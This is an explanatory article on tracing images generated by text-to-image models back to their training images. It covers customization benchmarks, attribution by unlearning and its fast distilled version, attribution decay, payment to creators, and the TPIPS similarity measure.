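Because customizing a model took little computation, Wang and colleagues could train more than 18,000 customized models. For 6,930 of them, the added picture (the "exemplar") was a single photo from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The other 11,362 each learned a style from a group of artworks, seven on average. Most of these groups came from Behance, a site where designers show their work, and 255 came from Artchive, an online collection of paintings by well-known artists.

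The researchers then generated more than four million images from the customized models. ChatGPT wrote some of the prompts, which put the object in a new situation, such as a V* cat grooming itself. Others followed a template and asked for the object in another medium, such as a watercolor or a tattoo, or for a new subject in the learned style. The team set aside 100 object classes, all of the Artchive styles and a separate set of prompts for testing.

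The test is a search problem in which a program ranks the exemplar and one million random images from LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, by their similarity to the generated picture. The main score is recall at 10, the share of true exemplars that appear among the first ten results. Random ranking would score about 0.001%.

A generated V* cat depends on both the exemplar and the many cat images in Stable Diffusion's original training data, but the test counts those other images as wrong answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this noise but argued that customization makes the exemplar unusually influential, so the scores are still informative on average. They also left out object classes for which the customized models did not reproduce the exemplar faithfully. The test therefore favors visible influence, which makes it easier for methods that search by resemblance.

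### Which feature space finds the right picture?

Wang and colleagues tested CLIP and five other feature spaces. DINO and MoCo come from networks trained on photos without labels, and ViT from one trained with labels. SSCD is designed to detect copied images, and ALADIN to compare artistic styles. The table shows recall at 10, in percent, averaged over four test sets for objects and four for styles. The "tuned" columns show the same feature spaces after extra training on the new dataset.

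| Feature space | Objects | Objects, tuned | Styles | Styles, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 55 | 60 | 20 | 23 |
| ViT | 50 | 57 | 23 | 24 |
| MoCo | 49 | 54 | 19 | 22 |
| CLIP | 34 | 46 | 20 | 28 |
| SSCD | 33 | 35 | 17 | 17 |
| ALADIN | 19 | 24 | 18 | 23 |

DINO, ViT and MoCo probably did best on objects because their networks had trained on ImageNet, the source of the exemplars. More surprisingly, ALADIN was no better at finding styles than the general-purpose networks. Every feature space scored lower on styles than on objects, except ALADIN, which scored about the same on both. Part of the difference is because the Artchive models have 12 exemplars on average, and ten results can't include them all.

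Scores also depended on the prompt. On the object classes set aside for testing, DINO scored 85% when the prompt put the object in a new situation but 57% when it specified a different medium. If a model draws a bird in charcoal, both bird photos and other charcoal drawings are reasonable answers, but only the one exemplar counts as correct in the test.

For the tuned versions, Wang and colleagues left each network as it was and trained a linear layer on top of it, which stretches and rotates the feature space. They used contrastive learning, in which a program sees many pairs at once and learns to tell which items belong together. If $t_i$ is the list of features for exemplar $i$ and $s_i$ the list for an image generated from it, the loss for that pair is

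$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(t_i^\top s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(t_i^\top s_j)} - \log\frac{\exp(t_i^\top s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(t_j^\top s_i)}$$

The loss is low when each exemplar is closer to its own generated image than to the others, and each generated image is closer to its own exemplar than to the others. The wrong answers during training were other exemplars rather than LAION images, because with LAION images the layer could have succeeded just by learning to tell ImageNet photos from web pictures. A second term in the loss kept the layer close to a pure rotation. The method failed without this term, and DINO's average for styles dropped to 8%, well below its score with no tuning.

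Tuning on objects usually helped with styles too, and the gains extended to unfamiliar classes and artists. As a control, the team made a second training set by having ordinary, uncustomized Stable Diffusion generate pictures from a caption of each real image. In these pairs, the real image had no known influence on the generated one. Averaged over objects and styles, CLIP's recall rose from 27.1% to 36.3% after tuning on customized pairs and to 35.9% after tuning on uncustomized ones. DINO's rose from 37.6% to 40.6% and 39.3%, respectively. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the layer learning how generated pictures resemble real ones, and less from it learning about influence.

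### From rankings to shares

A ranking isn't enough to divide a payment, so Wang and colleagues also converted similarities into percentages. If $s$ is a training image's similarity to the generated picture and $s_{(0)}$ is the highest similarity of any training image, then

$$\hat{P}(x) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; e^{(s - s_{(0)})/\tau} - \lambda\big)}{\sum_j \max\big(0,\; e^{(s_{(j)} - s_{(0)})/\tau} - \lambda\big)}$$

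The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the score falls as similarity falls, and $\lambda$ is a cut-off below which an image scores exactly zero. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in concept ablation.) The researchers chose both numbers to fit the known exemplars. Without this step, all the images got nearly the same tiny score, because the similarities range only from −1 to 1.

Wang and colleagues call the results soft influence scores, but each one estimates the chance that an image was the exemplar, assuming there was one. They also computed scores for ordinary Stable Diffusion images, which have no exemplar. In five examples from Zhu's slides, searched against all 400 million LAION images, the top-ranked image scored between 0.19% and 2.2%. The researchers noted that when many training images show the same thing, the scores spread more evenly among them. Nobody knew the true influences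 in these cases, so the percentages could not be checked.

To check whether the benchmark results also hold for ordinary training, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 random, unrelated photos from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. They then tested whether each feature space could find those photos among the LAION images. With 10 or 100 photos, the feature spaces that did well on the benchmark generally did well here too. With 1,000 the link was weaker, and a commercial model trains on far more. Wang and colleagues concluded that a gap remained between their test and attribution in general. The method also scores whole images, so it cannot credit one artist for a picture's subject and another for its style.

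Wang said in the university's article that the algorithm could be used to credit contributors, and that eventually "the goal is to fairly compensate data owners" who help create generative models. Zhu said in the same article that technology was "only one aspect" of the problem and that legislation and regulation also needed more work. Even with perfect attribution scores, people would still have to decide who pays, how much, and whether artists must agree first.

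## Tracing a generated image to its training images

The 2023 benchmark could test an attribution method only when the researchers had added a known influence themselves. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) used a counterfactual definition of influence for pictures from an ordinary model. Under this definition, a set of training images is influential if a model retrained from scratch without it can no longer produce the same picture.

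Nobody can apply the definition directly. A collection of $N$ images has $2^N$ subsets, and for the 118,287 training photos in MSCOCO that number has more than 35,000 digits. Even leaving out one photo at a time would mean training 118,287 models, at about 16 hours each. This method would also miss influence that photos share. If the collection has two nearly identical photos of a bus, removing either one alone changes little, because the other remains.

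An older shortcut, the influence function, estimates, without any retraining, the effect of leaving out a training image. It uses each image's gradient, which lists, for every weight in the model, how much the loss on that image would change if the weight rose slightly. Roughly, a training image scores high if the weight changes that affect its loss also affect the loss on the generated image. But the estimate holds only for very small changes to the weights. The gradients for a whole training set also take up so much space that researchers usually compress them, which makes the estimate less accurate.

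### Unlearning the generated picture

Wang and colleagues' method, attribution by unlearning (AbU), treats the generated picture as if it had been in the training data. It removes that picture from the model and then checks each training image. This takes one removal, while removing each training image in turn and checking the generated picture would take 118,287.

Simply raising the loss on the picture would damage the model's other abilities, as it did in the first attempts to remove Grumpy Cat. AbU therefore adds a penalty. Let $\hat z$ be the generated picture with its prompt, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the new ones. The quantity to minimize is

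$$-\mathcal{L}(\hat z, \theta) + \frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The first term makes the model worse at reproducing the generated image, and the second penalizes changes to weights that matter for the training data. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. The full matrix is far too large to store, so the researchers kept only its diagonal, which holds the average of each weight's squared gradient over many training images. Changing a weight with a high value would make the model worse on many of those images, so the penalty lets weights with low values change more freely.

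The penalty stands in for the total loss on the training set. That loss is close to a minimum after training, so when the weights move slightly, it changes roughly with the square of the distance they move. The penalty approximates this change without running the model on all the training images again.

To minimize the whole expression, the program updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)$$

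The gradient, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, points in the direction that raises the loss on the generated picture fastest. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ divides each weight's step by its Fisher value, so important weights move less. The overall step size is $\alpha$. One step was enough for the MSCOCO model, but customized versions of Stable Diffusion needed 100. As in concept ablation, the researchers changed only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers.

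If $\theta_{-\hat z}$ is the set of weights after unlearning, the score of a training image $z$ is the rise in its loss:

$$\text{score}(z) = \mathcal{L}(z,\theta_{-\hat z}) - \mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$$

Suppose the generated picture shows a bus. If unlearning that picture makes the model much worse at reconstructing a training photo of a bus but doesn't affect how well it reconstructs a photo of a pizza, the bus photo gets a high score and the pizza photo gets a score near zero.

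With a single, very small step, the score is proportional to the influence function:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_0)$$

This expression has the same value if $z$ and $\hat z$ are swapped, which is a good reason to expect the reversal to work. AbU takes larger steps and measures the loss directly, so the symmetry is no longer exact. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, point out that the reversal does not establish that a training image caused the output. The evidence supporting the reversal is experimental.

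### Retraining without the chosen images

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on MSCOCO, which is small enough to allow repeated retraining. They generated 110 images and had each attribution method choose the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 most influential training photos for each image. They then retrained the model from scratch without those photos. The MSCOCO experiments took about 77,000 hours of processor time in total.

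The researchers measured how much the loss on the generated picture rose when the model was retrained without certain photos. They also compared the pictures that the original and retrained models made from the same random noise and prompt. Diffusion models trained separately on the same data usually turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, so a large difference between the two pictures suggests that the missing photos mattered.

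The strongest competing method to AbU was D-TRAK, a form of influence function that Zheng, Pang and colleagues introduced in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2024). It computes gradients from a loss other than the training loss, and nobody fully understands why this helps. In the table, higher numbers are better. The loss figures are in thousandths and the pixel differences are in hundredths.

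| Photos chosen by | Loss rise, 500 removed | 1,000 | 4,000 | Pixel difference, 500 removed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| AbU | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.1 |

Removing photos at random raises the loss by 3.5 regardless of how many are removed, so this part of the rise probably comes from retraining itself. The original model made the picture, so any other model will fit it a little less well. Removing the 500 photos AbU chose raised the loss by a further 2.1, compared with 1.9 for D-TRAK's, a difference within the margin of error. D-TRAK did clearly better on pixel difference, and the two were about equal when the researchers compared pictures in CLIP's feature space. Neither method has a clear overall advantage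 on this model. DINO, which only looks for similar images, did not do much worse.

Without the Fisher penalty, the chosen photos were no better than random ones. Changing all the weights instead of only the cross-attention matrices reduced the rise in loss at 4,000 photos from 9.8 to 8.4.

AbU had a clearer advantage on the customization benchmark. Wang and colleagues took 400 pictures generated by 20 of the customized models and searched for the exemplars among 100,000 LAION images. AbU did about as well on objects as the feature spaces tuned for this benchmark, and much better on artists' styles. D-TRAK did worse than AbU, perhaps because its approximations are less accurate for larger models.

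AbU can also trace part of a generated image. For a scene with a motorcycle and a stop sign, the researchers unlearned only the pixels around one object at a time and got different training photos for each. The evidence is a sample image, with no measure of accuracy.

### From hours to milliseconds

Unlearning a picture took about two minutes, but scoring all the training photos took hours. Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents a picture, so hours of processor time for attribution could cost far more than the price of the picture. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang and colleagues trained a much faster method to imitate the slow one.

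They first improved the teacher. AbU's diagonal version of $F$ treats each weight separately. AbU+ uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which also captures how weights in the same layer interact. With 500 photos removed, the loss rise went from 5.57 with AbU to 5.83 with AbU+. D-TRAK still did slightly better on pixel difference (5.86, against 5.64 for AbU+).

The team then generated 5,000 pictures and had AbU+ rank the 10,000 training photos most similar to each one, which took about 1,250 hours of processor time. From these rankings, a small network learned a new feature space, $f$, in which influential photos lie close to the generated picture. Its inputs are DINO's features for the image and CLIP's features for the caption. For each training photo $z_i$, the similarity $r_i$ and the training error are

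$$r_i = \cos\big(f(\hat z), f(z_i)\big), \qquad \ell_i = \text{BCE}\big(\pi_i,\ \sigma(a r_i + b)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the photo's rank according to AbU+, scaled from near 0 for the most influential photo to 1 for the least. The function $\sigma$ and the learned numbers $a$ and $b$ turn the similarity into a predicted rank, and binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes its mismatch with $\pi_i$. A tenth of the examples were random photos from outside the 10,000, marked as least influential so the network also learned to reject unrelated images.

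Once the network has converted every training photo into a list of numbers, attribution only requires a search for the nearest ones:

| Method | Time per picture | Storage | Loss rise, 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-TRAK | 46.7 seconds | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| AbU | 2.28 hours | 438 MB | 5.57 | 9.78 |
| AbU+ | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |
| DINO and CLIP text, before training | 18.6 milliseconds | 578 MB | 4.88 | 8.02 |
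| DINO and CLIP text, after training | 18.7 milliseconds | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 |

The fast method takes far less time than the 21.5 seconds needed to generate the picture. It achieves about three-quarters of AbU+'s effect when 500 photos are removed and four-fifths when 4,000 are removed, after subtracting the 3.5 measured for random removal. The same features achieve about three-fifths before training. Training hardly improved the pixel-difference score, which at 1,000 photos was 5.30 both before and after.

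### Helmets and owls

Wang and colleagues also trained a version for Stable Diffusion, using captions and pictures from real users. Repeatedly retraining a model that large would take too much computing power, so they tested only whether the fast method agreed with AbU+. For each test picture, AbU+ ranked 100,000 candidates from LAION-400M, and the researchers checked how well the fast method reproduced that ranking. Training improved the agreement, but both methods could be wrong in the same way. The researchers acknowledge on the *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* project page that AbU+'s accuracy is hard to verify here.

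On MSCOCO, after training, image features predicted AbU+'s rankings better than text features did, but on Stable Diffusion, text features were necessary for good results. For a prompt about a warrior helmet, the top-ranked images showed helmets rather than faces wearing them. For a prompt that mentioned magical owls, the top-ranked images were full of owls, although the generated image had none.

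Captions may really determine which images matter in a model trained on such varied data. Or AbU+ may favor images with similar captions because it changes only the layers that connect words to the picture. This can't be the whole explanation, since the method changed the same layers in the MSCOCO model. Wang reported in the thesis defense announcement that the relative importance of text and images "shifts drastically across different settings", but did not name a cause.

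Influence scores may be unreliable for very large models in general. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which Wang and colleagues cite, found that influence functions performed poorly on a range of tasks and suggested that earlier successes came from favorable case studies. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of language models' training data, cites earlier evidence that influence scores mostly track the surface structure of a text and do poorly at recovering facts. Image generators may behave differently, but nobody has retrained a model the size of Stable Diffusion enough times to test this.

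Serrà and colleagues at Sony AI have improved on AbU for small models. They criticized it for using a fixed number of unlearning steps and for measuring the loss before and after unlearning with different random noise, which adds chance variation to the scores. Their method keeps training on the original data while it unlearns the generated picture, and stops when the loss on that picture is close to that of an untrained network. It uses the same noise for both measurements. It also divides each change in loss by the size of the losses, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. They reported that it beat existing methods by a large margin on three datasets, including MSCOCO, although the pictures were at most 64 pixels wide. But they wrote that unreliability was still keeping current methods out of practical use.

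### Could influence scores decide who gets paid?

Wang and colleagues present the fast method as a step toward paying contributors. Money could then go to the people whose work a customer's picture drew on. *Content ARCs* (2025), a proposal for managing creators' rights, notes that dividing a payment among billions of training items is impractical, but that attribution could limit the payment to the most influential ones. According to Adobe Research's *TokenTrace at CVPR 2026*, a 2023 system called EKILA combined attribution with automatic payment, but it based attribution on visual similarity. AbU's retraining results are better evidence of influence than similarity alone.

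One obstacle is that the fast method learns only how to rank training images, not how much each one influenced the result. The top-ranked photo might account for half of the measured influence or a thousandth of it. The researchers also tried predicting the influence scores, but the rankings were nearly useless, with a mean average precision of 0.009 compared with 0.724 for the method that learned ranks. A company could use the fast method to find candidates and run AbU+ only on those, but scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 15 minutes per picture. The fast method also inherits any errors in AbU+'s rankings, so contributors whose work AbU+ consistently overlooks would keep losing money.

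A deeper problem is that all these methods score images one at a time, although images affect the model in groups. If two photographers took nearly identical pictures of the same bridge, each picture might get a low score because the other could replace it. One remedy, based on the Shapley value from game theory, is to average an image's contribution over many random subsets of the training data, but this requires retraining the model many times.

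A 2026 study by Zheng Dai and David Gifford suggests that tracing a generated image gets harder as the training set grows. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how they built generators from many small networks, each trained on a different part of the data. They switched off every network trained on a given image to see what the generator would have made without it. Across 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, the largest change that any single removal could cause shrank as the training set grew. Often a generated picture stayed the same no matter which one image, or which one artist's entire work, they removed. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives an example in which they left out each of 744 artists in turn.

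Dai argues that if no single removal changes a picture, it makes little sense to credit any one source for it. This is consistent with the MSCOCO experiment, in which Wang and colleagues removed at least 500 photos at once, chosen to fit the picture. Removing a group of photos can change a picture even if removing any one of them would not. But then removal gives no obvious way to divide the credit within the group, and if contributors were paid only for individually necessary images, there might be nobody to pay.

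Scoring larger groups may be more practical. *GUDA* (2026) directly unlearns a whole group of training images to estimate what the model would be like without them. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), which is about generated music, proposes contracts based on a score for each creator's whole catalog. It treats the scores as noisy and shows that making them more precise can benefit both the creators and the company. Scoring by catalog also suits payment because each catalog has one payee, but attribution decay could still affect a small catalog.

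Payment doesn't have to depend on individual pictures. The Art Newspaper (2026) pointed out that a company could be liable for how it trained its model even if nobody can trace a given output. A license fee for using work in training would avoid the attribution problem, though it would not reward the artists whose work customers use most. For now, influence scores seem better suited to dividing part of such a fee among large catalogs than to calculating a royalty on each picture.

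### Similar in what respect?

Even a correct list of influential images doesn't show what each one contributed to the generated image. One photo may have contributed a pose and another a color scheme. Ordinary similarity measures such as LPIPS combine all aspects of similarity into one number. Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity (TPIPS), the measure in the July 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, scores one named aspect at a time.

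To train it, the researchers collected about one million human judgments on 24,342 sets of three generated images. A language model wrote three variations of each prompt so that the images would differ in several ways at once. For each aspect, five people chose the odd one out or said they couldn't tell. An image could be the odd one out for color but not for background.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-Embedding, an open model that handles images and text. If $s_{23}$ is its similarity score for images 2 and 3 in the named respect, the predicted chance that people will choose image 1 is

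$$p_1 = \frac{e^{s_{23}/\tau}}{e^{s_{23}/\tau} + e^{s_{13}/\tau} + e^{s_{12}/\tau}}$$

Image 1 is therefore the likely choice when the other two are very alike. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the prediction favors the most similar pair. Training brings these predictions closer to the votes. The trained model can then score any two images without a third.

The main test measured how often a randomly chosen person agreed with each model's choice:

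| Judge | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding before fine-tuning | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% |
| TPIPS, images processed separately | 64.1% |
| TPIPS, images processed together | 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

Gemini reached 62.0% when it could see all three images at once, still below TPIPS. A model could exceed the human figure of 67.5%. For example, if three people choose one image and two choose another, two random votes match 52% of the time, but a model that picks the majority's choice agrees with 60% of the votes. TPIPS may therefore have more room for improvement than its 2.8-point gap from the human figure suggests.

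The researchers also tested TPIPS on the output of 17 image-editing and 3D programs that it had not seen in training. People chose which of two results was closer to a reference image in a given respect. TPIPS matched their choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method that scored images in pairs. People agreed with each other ten percentage points more often than TPIPS agreed with them.

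Other researchers have begun to use TPIPS. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) used it to train a program that varies a set of generated images in the respect a user asks for. On average, the sets were 2.3 times as varied as ordinary ones according to TPIPS, but the program was trained on that measure, so human ratings are better evidence. Raters found the new sets more varied than those of each rival method in 64% to 96% of comparisons.

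TPIPS cannot fully separate one aspect from the rest of an image. When asked to compare only the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things. TPIPS also takes much more computation than LPIPS, and searching a collection requires a separate index for each aspect. AI models proposed the aspects in the training data, so the data may lack differences that people notice but those models don't detect.

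In the thesis, Wang presents TPIPS as a tool for analyzing attribution results in more detail. For example, it could distinguish influential images that share a generated picture's brushwork from those that share its subject, which the 2023 method could not do. The TPIPS paper demonstrates the measure on image search and on judging other programs' output, but not on attribution. A color scheme shared with a training image would not prove that the generated picture got its colors from that image. Testing that would still require removing images and retraining the model.
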